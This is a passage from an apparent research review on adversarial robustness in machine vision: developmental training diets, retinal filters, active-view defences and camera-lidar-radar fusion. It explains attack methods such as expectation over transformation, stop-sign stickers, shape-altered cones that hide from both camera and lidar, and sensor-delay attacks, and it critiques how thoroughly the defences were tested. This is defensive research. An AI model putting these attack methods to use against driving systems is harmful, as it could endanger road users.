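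The diet imitates three aspects of vision that start out poor and improve together, each at its own measured rate. Contrast takes longer to mature than sharpness.

- **Sharpness (visual acuity).** The team blurs each picture by an amount σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x), where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is the acuity. With a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and falls to 0.3 at 20/20.
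- **Contrast sensitivity.** The team splits each picture into its spatial frequencies and deletes those with too little power. The threshold is T = P·β·(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1), where P is the power of the strongest frequency, C is contrast sensitivity (from 0 to 1) and t is age in months. The constants β and λ set the starting threshold and how fast it falls. With β at 0.0001, a network with no contrast sensitivity loses every frequency that has less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.
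- **Colour.** Each picture is a mixture of a grey version and the full-colour one, and the share of colour grows with age.

Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a small dataset and kept three. DVD-P favours accuracy, DVD-S favours shape, and DVD-B is a compromise. They differ partly in how quickly the simulated age increases. Each pass through the training data adds four months in DVD-P, two in DVD-B and one in DVD-S, so DVD-S trains the longest with poor vision. The tests used unaltered pictures for all the networks.

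The team then used the same settings on ecoset, which has 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. A normally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and was 63.0% accurate. DVD-P raised the shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S reached a shape bias of 90%, close to that of four-year-olds (90%) and adults (96%). Shape bias also rose with training on ImageNet and in eight other network designs.

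Lu and colleagues call this the strongest reliance on shape yet reported, which is true only if generative classifiers are excluded. Jaini and colleagues had already measured 99% for Imagen. The diet's achievement is getting close to that figure with a small network and a modest number of pictures.

Contrast mattered more than blur. The network trained with only the development of contrast sensitivity had a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone and 85% for all three aspects together. The team trained only one network for each combination, but a gap of 32 points is unlikely to be chance. They suggest that strong contrasts tend to mark an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly carry texture. If so, deleting the weak frequencies removes many of the patterns that networks would otherwise learn to rely on.

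The order of the ages also mattered. With the ages shuffled, a network saw the same mixture of good and bad pictures at random, and its shape bias stayed lower for most of training than with the natural order.

Lu and colleagues used IllusionBench to test whether networks can put a shape together from scattered parts, because a high score on cue-conflict images might not show that they can. The elements of each IllusionBench scene form a hidden shape, such as a guitar made of city buildings. DVD-S found the shape in 36.2% of the scenes, compared with 8.7% for a normally trained network and 14.3% for one trained on pictures with altered textures, even though such training produces a high shape bias.

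The same test included general-purpose models such as GPT-4o (15.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.2%). The paper says the team explicitly asked these models to spot the shape, but the prompt printed in its methods asks only for the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that names something in the visible scene has followed that prompt, so these scores are weak evidence of whether it can see the hidden shape.

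### Better on damage, barely tested on attacks

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of ordinary image damage at five strengths. When the damage was severe, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as a normally trained network on noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate on faults such as heavy compression and missing pixels. The gains on blur are the least surprising, because the training diet contains so much blur. The gains on rain and snow are better evidence that the training generalizes, since the diet includes neither.

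DVD-B also lost accuracy at roughly the same rate as 20 human participants as pictures became more blurred. Blur is the only kind of damage for which the team compared it with people. They don't report error consistency (κ), so we don't know whether the diet makes a network fail on the same pictures as people do.

The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Some of the paper's "black-box attacks" are types of random noise, which are common corruptions, so the diet's gains on them belong with the results above. The real attacks were the fast gradient sign method, a one-step variant called FGM, and PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent at each attack's strongest setting.

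| Attack | Normally trained network | Developmental diet (DVD-B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 17 | 40 |
| FGM | 13 | 32 |
| PGD | 11 | 39 |

At their strongest setting, PGD and the fast gradient sign method could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a quarter of one brightness step and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. If the original pixel values are whole numbers, saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round every change away. The diet more than tripled accuracy against PGD at this setting, but the network still misclassified 61% of pictures.

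The team doesn't report results under AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. The lack of an adaptive attack matters less than for many defences, because the diet changes only the training images and the finished network has no filter in front of it that could hide its gradients. The small perturbation budget is a bigger problem, because nothing in these results suggests that the network would keep much of its accuracy at 4/255.

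Lu and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against the gradient-based attacks but worse than the diet networks on random noise and most other kinds of image damage. They took 4.6 times as long to train as the diet networks, and their shape bias was lower than that of any diet network. A preference for shape and resistance to attack are therefore largely separate, and texture bias can't be the main reason attacks succeed.

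### A filter modelled on the retina

Yue and colleagues imitated part of the eye itself. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells in the retina, and they help to smooth out visual noise. The team's filter treats each pixel as a cell with a voltage V. The current that reaches cell i from its neighbour j is

I = g · (V_j − V_i),

where g is the strength of the connection. A cell that differs sharply from its neighbours is pulled towards them, so an isolated change to one pixel fades. The team simulates 300 milliseconds of this activity for each picture and passes every cell's largest voltage to an ordinary network. The filter's settings come from biology and stay fixed while the network trains. In some versions, the team also added salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) to the training pictures. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

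| Network behind the filter | Fast gradient sign method | PGD | Fast gradient sign method, after training with noise | PGD, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 75.7 | 83.1 |
| VGG-19 | 70.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Inception-V3 | 56.0 | 43.6 | 79.4 | 85.0 |

Accuracy without an attack was about 89%, so the best of these networks seem to lose almost no accuracy under attack, but the results look too good. Yue and colleagues describe PGD as the stronger attack, yet after training with noise, two of the three networks did better under it than under the weaker attack. When extra steps make an attack weaker, it is usually because the gradient is leading it in the wrong direction.

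Another of the team's findings supports the same conclusion. They rewrote the filter as network layers that gradients can pass through, and the benefit disappeared when they let gradients through during training. They compare this to biology, where the cortex sends no error signals back to the retina. A less favourable explanation is that the filter mostly hides the gradient from the attacker, like the defence that rounds pixel values. Testing the filter with an adaptive attack is the only way to distinguish between these explanations.

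Even if the protection is real, these figures cover only adversarial attacks. They don't show that the filter helps with fog or compression, or that it makes a network's errors more like a person's.

### Sharp centres and children's videos

The eye also samples a scene unevenly, with a sharp centre and a blurred surround. Elsayed and colleagues imitated this with a "retinal layer" in front of their networks, but they could still find perturbations that fooled networks, because an attacker can compute gradients through a fixed blur. This kind of sampling might still make a network's use of detail more human-like. But a fixed sharp centre has a weakness as a defence, because the attacker knows where it is. Lu and colleagues note that their diet leaves out some aspects of human vision, including active visual sampling, in which the viewer moves the sharp centre around.

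The diet also lacks the objects a child sees and the angles it sees them from, which recordings from a child's head-mounted camera would add. Lu and colleagues point to Orhan and Lake (2024), who trained networks on a child's view of the world, and to Sheybani and others (2023), who found that the order of infant videos affects how rich the learned features are. These results concern what a network can learn to recognise, and aren't evidence that it would cope better with image damage, resist an attack or make the same mistakes as a person.

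Lu and colleagues propose combining such videos with their diet, which would make a network's training even more like a child's visual experience. But the child who wore the camera influenced what it recorded by turning towards things, picking them up and looking again when something was unclear. A network trained on the recording gets the results of those choices without making any itself.

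## Does moving around an object make a machine harder to fool?

Moving a camera helps against adversarial patterns that work from only a few viewpoints, but does little against patterns designed to work from many. Systems trained to choose where to look next resist both kinds fairly well in simulation. However, the systems' own designers ran these attacks, using visible patterns on objects. They didn't test changes an attacker makes to an image after it is captured.

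### The dispute over road signs

In 2017 Jiajun Lu and others argued that adversarial road signs were no great threat to self-driving cars. They photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and a neural network classified most of the photographs correctly. A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, so a pattern that works only within a narrow range of distances would cause a brief error at most.

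Anish Athalye and others responded the same year with objects that fool a network from many viewpoints. An attack computed for a single picture depends on exactly how its pixels line up, and a small turn of the camera can spoil it. Their method, expectation over transformation (EoT), looks for one pattern that works on average across many views:

max over p of the average, over camera positions s, of L( f( A(p, o; s) ), y ).

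Here p is the pattern, o is the camera's picture without it, and A works out how the pattern would look from position s. L is the network's loss for the correct label y. The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random set of viewpoints and other conditions, such as lighting.
2. Render the object with the current pattern under each of them.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each picture, and average the gradients.
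4. Change the pattern in the direction that raises the average loss.

Details that help the attack from one angle but hurt it from another tend to cancel out in the average, so the final pattern contains mostly features that work from many angles. Athalye's group used the method to 3D-print a turtle that a network labelled "rifle" from most viewpoints, although people could see it was a turtle. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and others put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car. The changing view from an approaching car therefore does not always defeat such an attack, although the experiment tested only a road-sign classifier and not a complete driving system.

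Later attacks that researchers call "physical" vary in how realistically they were tested. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 physical attacks on machine vision, including four tested on "real-world data" and another four tested only in a driving simulator or game engine.

### What extra views can do

Suppose a machine looks at an object from five viewpoints and takes a majority vote, and an attack succeeds on 30% of views. If the views fail independently and every fooled view gives the same wrong answer, the attack wins the vote when it fools at least three of them:

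10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163.

Voting therefore cuts the success rate from 30% to about 16%. The same sum for other attacks gives:

| Success on a single view (%) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against a vote of five (%) | 0.9 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 99.1 |

Taking a majority vote across views weakens any attack that succeeds on fewer than half of them and strengthens any that succeeds on more than half. An attacker who optimises over many viewpoints is trying to pass that threshold.

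Views are unlikely to fail independently, because they show the same pattern on the same object. If an attack always fools either all five views or none, voting leaves a 30% success rate at 30%. In an intermediate case, an attack might fool 10% of views for half of the objects and 50% for the other half. Voting then reduces the average success rate from 30% to only about 25%, because it doesn't lower the rate for the second half.

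A machine might do better than a simple vote if it could find the views where the attack fails and give them more weight.

### A system that chooses its next view

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained a system, known as EAD, to choose and combine views. A perception model merges each new picture with a stored summary of the earlier ones, and a policy decides how to move the camera. At step t,

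(ŷₜ, bₜ) = f(oₜ, bₜ₋₁) and aₜ ~ π(bₜ).

The perception model f takes the new picture oₜ and the old summary bₜ₋₁, and produces an answer ŷₜ and an updated summary bₜ. The policy π uses that summary to choose a camera movement aₜ, which combines a sideways turn with a turn up or down. The camera then takes another picture and the cycle repeats, for up to four steps in the face-recognition tests.

For faces, an existing recognition network converts each picture into 512 numbers. A transformer takes the numbers from all the pictures so far and produces a combined description of the face, along with the next movement. Because the team left the recognition network unchanged, it is as easy to fool on any single view as before, so the protection has to come from choosing and combining the views.

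Wu and colleagues first trained the perception model with random camera movements, then trained both parts together. Some of the training pictures had patches of random noise, but none had a computed attack. Gradients had to pass through the simulator so that errors in the final answer could be used to adjust the earlier choice of movement.

In theory, with unlimited data and a suitable training objective, the policy learns to choose the view that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the system is evenly split between two identities, which is one bit of uncertainty. A view from the left that shifted the odds to 90:10 would leave about 0.47 bits, while a view from the right that shifted them to 60:40 would leave about 0.97, so the policy would choose the left view. But low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a patch can make a network confident in a wrong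 one.

EAD looked only one step ahead, and sometimes returned to views it had already seen. The same group addressed this with REIN-EAD, which Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. It learns by trial and error over as many as 16 steps, so the simulator no longer has to supply gradients. The reward at each step is

rₜ = L(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − γ · L(ŷₜ, y),

which is roughly how much the loss for the correct answer has fallen since the previous step. The constant γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. Without this discount, a loss that fell from 2.0 to 1.5 and then to 0.5 would earn rewards of 0.5 and 1.0. These add up to 1.5, the whole improvement from start to finish. The policy can therefore accept a less useful view now if it leads to a better answer later.

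When Yang and colleagues rewarded only lower uncertainty, an attack designed for many viewpoints succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 7.4% for REIN-EAD in the main results. They suggest that a reward that doesn't depend on the correct label can encourage confident mistakes. The table for this comparison lists 4.2% for REIN-EAD, apparently because its figures are in the wrong columns.

REIN-EAD also trained on a different kind of patch, which the team computed with PGD against the recognition network before training began and mixed into the training pictures. This is adversarial training, even though the attacks stay fixed throughout. The team nevertheless calls the method "adversary-agnostic", and in its tables it labels several rival defences, but not REIN-EAD, as adversarially trained.

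### The face tests

Both teams tested their systems on 3D faces reconstructed from photographs of celebrities. The attacker wore a patch, shaped like glasses in the published examples, that covered 8% of the picture. In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to be taken for a particular other person, and in a dodging attack, to avoid being recognised. Each success rate comes from about 100 pairs of faces. The designers limited the camera's range so that it couldn't turn until the patch was out of sight.

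The strongest ready-made attack, 3DAdv, optimises a patch over viewpoints up to 15 degrees from the front. Against an undefended network, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time as the viewpoint varied within that range. In the voting table, extra views within this range don't help.

The next table, from Yang and colleagues, shows what each part of the defence contributes, measured by the success rate of impersonation attacks in percent. MIM optimises a patch for one view, EoT allows for changes such as rotation and lighting, and GenAP uses an image generator to make the patch.

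| Defence | MIM | EoT | GenAP | 3DAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Random movement, with an ordinary network combining the views | 4.2 | 5.1 | 8.3 | 76.8 |
| Random movement, with the recurrent perception model | 18.1 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 30.8 |
| Recurrent model with a learned policy | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Full REIN-EAD | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Random movement is nearly enough to stop the first three attacks, which supports the 2017 argument as it applies to patterns that don't account for changes in viewpoint. 3DAdv still succeeds against random movement more than three-quarters of the time.

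The recurrent model reduces that to 30.8%, but with random movement it does worse than the simple combination of views against the other three attacks. The learned policy makes a clear difference in all four columns. The final reduction against 3DAdv, from 11.3% to 7.4%, is about four attacks in a hundred and could easily be chance. The original EAD had already reached 7.2% with only four steps and random-noise patches. Planning further ahead therefore didn't measurably improve the defense against this attack, but it removed the need for a special simulator.

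The starting figure of 98% is uncertain because the main results give 89% for impersonation and 98% for dodging on the undefended network, while an appendix swaps the two figures. The improvement is far too large for this discrepancy to affect the conclusion.

Dodging attacks succeeded more often. Those made with 3DAdv fooled REIN-EAD 13.5% of the time when the patch covered 8% of the picture and 34.0% of the time when it covered 12%. The system had trained on patches covering 10%. Slightly larger adversarial glasses could therefore remove much of the protection.

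Neither defence lost accuracy on faces without a patch. The undefended network scored 88.9%, EAD 90.5% and REIN-EAD 89.0%. However, EAD's accuracy fell when it kept looking for more than the four steps it was trained for.

### Objects and vehicles

For object classification, Yang and colleagues used 3D scans of real objects in 176 categories and held back 1,192 objects for testing. The patch covered 20% of the area around the object as seen from the front. The camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side and as far up as directly overhead. An attack optimised over this whole range of viewpoints fooled the undefended classifier 96.2% of the time and REIN-EAD 4.3% of the time.

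The wide range of viewing angles makes this result harder to interpret than the face tests. A patch on the front of an object is hard to see from the side or from above, so REIN-EAD may have succeeded partly by finding views that show little of the patch. That would still be a benefit of movement, but it wouldn't show that the system can recognise an object with the patch in full view.

The driving tests measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds vehicles and other objects in the right place and falls when it makes false detections. The table shows it as a percentage, with ranges where a result covers several attacks. The detectors and scoring differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

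| Test | Undefended, no patch | Undefended, with patch | Defended, no patch | Defended, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, patches on roadside billboards | 46.6 | 30.6–34.2 | 46.6 | 39.3–39.5 |
| REIN-EAD, cars from an image generator | 88.6 | 9.1–28.4 | 94.3 | 91.1–92.1 |
| REIN-EAD, cars in a driving simulator | 81.0 | 28.5–38.9 | 83.2 | 82.0–82.9 |

EAD recovered roughly half of the precision that the detector lost to the billboard patches. REIN-EAD recovered almost all of it when the patch was on the vehicle itself. It also worked against a camouflage pattern in colours taken from the surroundings, which defeated defences that try to find and erase a patch.

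The simulator test is easier than it looks, because all 41 vehicle models had appeared in training, though in other locations. The camera could also move up to 60 degrees to either side of a vehicle before the system gave its final answer, whereas a real car approaching a hazard can view it only from positions along the road. REIN-EAD takes 11.5 milliseconds to compute each face-recognition decision, but moving a real camera to as many as 16 positions would take much longer.

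None of the object or driving tests included a randomly moving camera for comparison. The rival defences received a single view, so part of REIN-EAD's lead may come from having more pictures. In the face tests, extra pictures alone were nearly enough to stop three of the four attacks.

### How hard did the designers attack their own systems?

An adaptive attack on a moving camera has to account for how the patch affects where the camera goes next. Ideally, the attacker would compute gradients through the entire sequence of pictures and movements. This takes nearly 90 gigabytes of memory for only four steps, although recomputing parts of the calculation reduces the amount.

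The designers' main adaptive attack avoids the problem by ignoring the policy and assuming that the camera moves at random within the permitted range. It optimises the patch to work on average over all those movements. The designers also attacked each part separately. One attack pushed the stored summary far from its normal value, and another tried to make the policy keep the camera still.

On the scanned objects, the main adaptive attack fooled REIN-EAD 29.0% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the strongest ready-made attack. REIN-EAD still did better than the best rival defence, which failed 45.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues claim a 95% reduction in attack success across their tasks, but the adaptive attack's success rate fell by only 71%, from 100% against the undefended classifier.

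The results for faces suggest that a better attack may exist. The main adaptive attack fooled REIN-EAD in 4.2% of impersonation attempts, while 3DAdv, which uses no knowledge of the defence, fooled it in 7.4%. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as 3DAdv, because they could reuse its patch.

The tests of EAD show a similar sign. An attack that followed the gradients through all four steps succeeded 7.3% of the time at impersonation and 15.8% at dodging, while a cruder attack that assumed random movement succeeded 8.3% and 22.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues think the full gradients may have become too small or too large to be useful. If so, the defence makes some of its weaknesses hard for this attack to find. The team couldn't run the full attack on REIN-EAD because 16 steps needed too much memory, so its better scores against adaptive attacks may partly reflect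 less thorough testing.

All of these attacks took place in simulation. Neither team tested its system with a printed patch and a real camera, which would add motion blur, changing light and imprecise movements. The code for REIN-EAD is public, so other researchers could try to break it.

The tests also had no human participants, so they don't measure how close these systems come to human performance. Wu and colleagues write that people effortlessly spot misplaced patches in 3D scenes. They cite two works for this, but one of them, an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, briefly showed people flat pictures and didn't test patches or movement.

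Some of the cases where REIN-EAD failed might also be difficult for people. When a patch hid the face of a green doll, the system kept classifying the doll as broccoli. It also remained uncertain about a partly eaten apple with a patch on it. Yang and colleagues interpret the apple result as a sign that the system has trouble when an attack coincides with an unusual shape. Without testing people on the same pictures, we can't tell whether these failures reflect a gap between human and machine perception or too little visible information.

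### Attacks on agents that already move

Movement can also give an attacker more to exploit. In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated agents that explore a house to answer questions such as which room contains the chessboard. These agents base their answers on a series of recent views, so an attack on one view may not be enough to fool them.

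The attack first uses gradients to estimate how much each view contributed to the correct answer, and selects the three most important. It then changes the texture and shape of the objects visible in those views. An object that appears in several of them receives a combined change, weighted toward the more important views. In the chessboard example, the attack altered a sofa and a laptop. The agent had used the furniture to recognize that it was in the living room, so changing the furniture was a better way to mislead it than changing the chessboard.

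Liu and colleagues optimised the changes over five positions around each object so that they would keep working as the agent moved. Each pixel value in the rendered picture could change by at most 32 brightness steps. They intended the changes to be imperceptible, but changes that large could easily show on a plain sofa.

They report that the attack worked much better than earlier attacks on 3D objects, and that it also worked on a renderer for which they had no gradients. They also found that most of the agents were more sensitive to an object's texture than to its shape, as many image classifiers are.

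These agents moved to find an answer and weren't trained to resist attacks, so the result shows that movement alone doesn't make a machine safe, but it isn't a test of EAD or REIN-EAD. The attacker could also alter every object in the important views, which gave it more freedom than an attacker who can only add a patch.

### When the change comes after the camera

Everything so far assumes that the attacker changes the scene. A moving camera then has an advantage because a pattern on an object has to work from every position the camera could take. An attacker who can alter the picture files doesn't have this problem, because they can change each picture separately.

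If REIN-EAD takes 16 pictures of a face, each 112 by 112 pixels, the attacker can adjust about 602,000 values (16 × 37,632). Small changes to individual pictures can reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. If an attack succeeds on nearly every view, voting won't help, and there may be no better view for a policy to find.

Movement might still help against an attacker who is too slow to compute a new change for each picture. A change computed for one view may fail on the next, as the altered stop signs did in 2017. However, Li and colleagues' survey includes a real-time attack on object detectors. A recurrent model might also detect inconsistencies between the altered pictures, but neither EAD nor REIN-EAD has been tested against this threat model.

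Tampering with a camera's images is harder than putting a sticker on a sign, but the survey describes an attack called HitM that does it by intercepting the camera's data before the operating system processes it. The attacker can then alter everything the camera sends, whichever way it points.

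## Do additional sensors make a machine harder to fool?

Additional sensors usually make a machine harder to fool through any one of them. For example, an attacker who intercepts a car's camera data does not control its lidar or radar. But the improvement can be small, and a single object of the right shape can deceive two or three sensors at once. Most of the evidence comes from software for self-driving cars, where fooling the machine usually means making it miss an obstacle.

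A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and returns far fewer points, but it also measures speed and works in fog and darkness. A sticker on a parked car changes the colours a camera records but hardly affects how long a laser pulse takes to return. To hide the car from both the camera and the lidar, an attacker has to produce two physically different kinds of false signal in the same place at the same moment.

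### Where the signals meet

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data before a network processes it, for example by adding distance as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and combines the results near the end. Many current systems fall in between and merge the sensors' intermediate features. Some researchers use "late fusion" for merging features just before the last layers, while others reserve the term for combining finished detections.

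The simplest form of late fusion averages the camera and lidar networks' scores and reports a car if the result is positive. Suppose the camera network gives a car +4 and the lidar network gives it +3. The average is +3.5, so the system reports the car. If an attack on the camera lowers its score to −8, the average falls to (−8 + 3) / 2 = −2.5, and the system misses the car even though the lidar network still detects it. The two scores have equal weight, but the camera's can override the lidar's because nothing limits how far it can fall. Limiting each score to between −3 and +3 would raise the average only to zero, so the system would still miss the car.

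A designer could instead report a car whenever either network detects one. Suppose an attack on the camera hides the car 30% of the time, an attack on the lidar hides it 20% of the time, and the two fail independently. Both networks then miss the car only 6% of the time. But an attacker can now create a phantom car by fooling just one sensor. Requiring both networks to agree makes phantoms harder to create but real cars easier to hide, because the system loses the car if either network misses it, which happens 44% of the time in this example.

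Early fusion produces no separate camera and lidar scores to limit or compare. In a linear model, the single score is the sum of a camera term and a lidar term. Small changes to many camera values add up, but they can't alter the lidar term. The detection survives if the original score is larger than the biggest reduction those changes can cause. Adding a lidar therefore helps if it raises the score or if training puts less weight on the camera. Deep networks are more complicated, but the number of sensors alone doesn't determine their robustness either.

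### Noticing a disagreement

A consistency check compares the sensors before the system relies on their combined answer. In the example, scores of −8 and +3 are far enough apart to raise an alarm. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest a similar measure for distances:

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar),

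where d is each sensor's estimate of the distance to an object and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. (They add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the camera network puts a car at 40 metres, give or take 3, and the radar puts it at 25, give or take 1, then e = 15/4 = 3.75. If the radar estimate were 38 metres, e would be 0.5.

A large e shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's reading with a prediction based on the preceding moments, since a car that was clearly detected a second ago is probably still there. They haven't tested this. Braking at every disagreement would be cautious, but it would let an attacker stop cars by disturbing one sensor. A third sensor could help identify the faulty one, unless the attacker fools two of the three.

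Sensor data can also conflict when none of it is false. Li and colleagues' survey describes an attack called DejaVu that delays one sensor's data. Delaying the lidar data by a single frame cut a fusion detector's average precision by 88.5%. Comparing sensors won't help, however, if they all give the same wrong answer.

### Attacks on one sensor

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* that fusion improves robustness to attacks on one sensor. They built four versions of one object detector: camera alone, lidar alone, early fusion and late fusion. They trained all four from scratch, because a network already trained on photographs might have learned to ignore the lidar. They tested them on 202 road scenes from a dataset published by Waymo, a self-driving car company, and got similar results on KITTI, another driving dataset.

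The study measured mean average precision (mAP), which averages a detector's precision over types of object and here runs from 0 to 1. On unaltered data, early fusion scored 0.361, late fusion 0.350, the camera alone 0.322 and the lidar alone 0.238. The team then attacked one sensor at a time with PGD, limiting how much each pixel value could change in the camera attack and how far each point could move in the lidar attack.

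Both fusion networks generally resisted these attacks better than the network that used only the attacked sensor. Early fusion did much better than late fusion when the attack could alter the whole image, but the two differed little when it could alter only the areas around cars, or only the lidar data. Every version did very badly under the largest whole-image changes tested.

Adversarial training, the most dependable defence for image classifiers, often made the fusion networks worse. Training the early-fusion network on whole-image attacks of up to two brightness steps cut its score on unaltered data from 0.361 to 0.200 and made it less robust to all but the strongest camera attacks. It also became more vulnerable to lidar attacks, perhaps because it had learned to depend on the sensor that was not attacked during training. Training on attacks against both sensors worked better, but the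 improvement was small and some networks still lost robustness.

*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a fusion network can fail badly when an attacker changes only the image. The team attacked AVOD, a camera-lidar detector, on 3,000 KITTI scenes. They knew the network's internal details and set no fixed limit on the size of the change, but their search minimised it along with the detector's confidence. The attack made vehicles disappear 94.2% of the time and pedestrians and cyclists 97.1%. It also made AVOD report nonexistent vehicles 89.1% of the time, even though the team allowed these only where the lidar had recorded some points. A single patch designed to hide any vehicle worked 64.0% of the time, while patches of random noise never did.

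Attacking a sensor can be effective even if that sensor has little influence on ordinary scenes. AVOD normally relies mostly on its lidar. When Park and colleagues paired images with lidar data from different scenes, it still placed 91% of the boxes where the lidar data indicated. But those images weren't designed to lower the score for a particular car. In the averaging example, an unrelated image might give a camera score near zero, so the lidar score would determine the result, whereas an attack drives the camera score to −8.

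Park and colleagues tried several defences, but none removed the problem. Training on images with added fog, snow and other common corruptions reduced the disappearance rate only from 94% to 92%. Adversarial training reduced it to 63%, and reduced phantoms from 89% to 51%. A fusion layer designed to tolerate noise in one sensor reduced phantoms further, to 39%, but disappearances only to 80%. Adversarial training and the fusion layer both made the detector less accurate on normal scenes.

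Neither study compares a modern fusion detector with a camera-only one under the same attack. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Fusion is Not Enough*, using adversarial patches on 375 frames from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars with cameras, lidar and radar. They tested six camera-lidar detectors and one camera-only detector, BEVFormer, with patches placed on the target object or on the road. They left the lidar data unchanged. The table's second and third columns show the detector's confidence in the target object, and the last two show mean average precision (mAP) for the whole scene.

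| Detector | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, patch on object | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
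| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

A patch on the object cut the fusion detectors' confidence by 79% on average, from 0.728 to 0.156, and that of the camera-only detector, BEVFormer, by 90%. The lidar therefore gave some protection, but not enough to detect the object reliably. The road patch harmed only the two BEVFusion detectors, which were sensitive to changes anywhere in the image. With this patch in the scene, BEVFusion-PKU did worse than BEVFormer, so a system with lidar can still do worse under attack than a good camera-only one.

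Cheng and colleagues also photographed pedestrians with and without a physical patch, in scenes arranged to match existing ones from nuScenes. They substituted the photographs in 30 frames and kept the original lidar data. With the patch, average detection confidence for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217.

### One object that deceives several sensors

The calculation that gave a 6% chance of hiding a car from both sensors assumed that the sensors fail independently. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed that this assumption need not hold if someone changes an object's shape. The shape affects both how the object looks in a picture and where laser pulses strike it, so a single change can mislead both networks.

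The researchers started with digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, and moved points on the surface by up to 2 centimetres along each axis. They used simulated camera and lidar views to compute the gradients that guided these changes. They attacked networks from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use fixed rules to combine finished detections. An attack counted as successful only if both the camera and lidar networks missed the object, because no rule for combining their outputs could then recover it.

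In 100 KITTI scenes for each object, the altered cone and bench went undetected by both networks every time, and the toy car did so 91% to 97% of the time. When the changes were limited to 1 centimetre instead of 2, the cone still went undetected 93% of the time, and at half a centimetre, 76%. Random dents of about the same average size as the 2-centimetre changes worked only 8% of the time. The attack required full knowledge of the networks, but objects made for one combination of networks fooled another about 75% of the time.

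Cao and colleagues tested a full-size printed object with a lidar but not with a camera. The lidar system detected an ordinary 75-centimetre cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. For the test with both sensors, they printed the altered cone at less than a sixth of its real size and put it on a miniature paper road, where both networks failed to detect it at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

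Adding radar doesn't necessarily make a machine harder to fool. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object with a smooth metal surface to deflect radar, a coloured patch to mislead the camera, and reflective properties that interfere with lidar. The object needs no power supply or synchronised equipment, because it is in the right place for every sensor.

Many detectors also combine recent measurements with current ones, so an object that an attack hides from the latest data may still be visible in the older data. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to these older measurements. The researchers insert a digital traffic cone into nuScenes recordings, calculate how it would have appeared to the sensors at each earlier moment, and optimise it over the whole sequence. They report that this suppressed detection of the cone by three detectors, two of which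 combine cameras with lidar.

An attacker can also try to fake the same object in the data from several sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) inserted matching images and lidar points for a car or pedestrian into 400 KITTI scenes, and the detector reported the phantom in 85.5% of them. This is weak evidence about fusion because the detector was built on PointPillars, which was designed for lidar data, so the lidar points alone might have produced many of the detections. The attack was also digital. A real attacker would have to aim a laser projector and a device that interferes with the lidar at a moving car, and keep the two synchronised.

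### Camera and radar

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar systems on nuScenes, changing one sensor's data at a time. Two systems, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate distance. The table shows results at the strongest settings for the two detectors and one distance system, Cam&mmWave.

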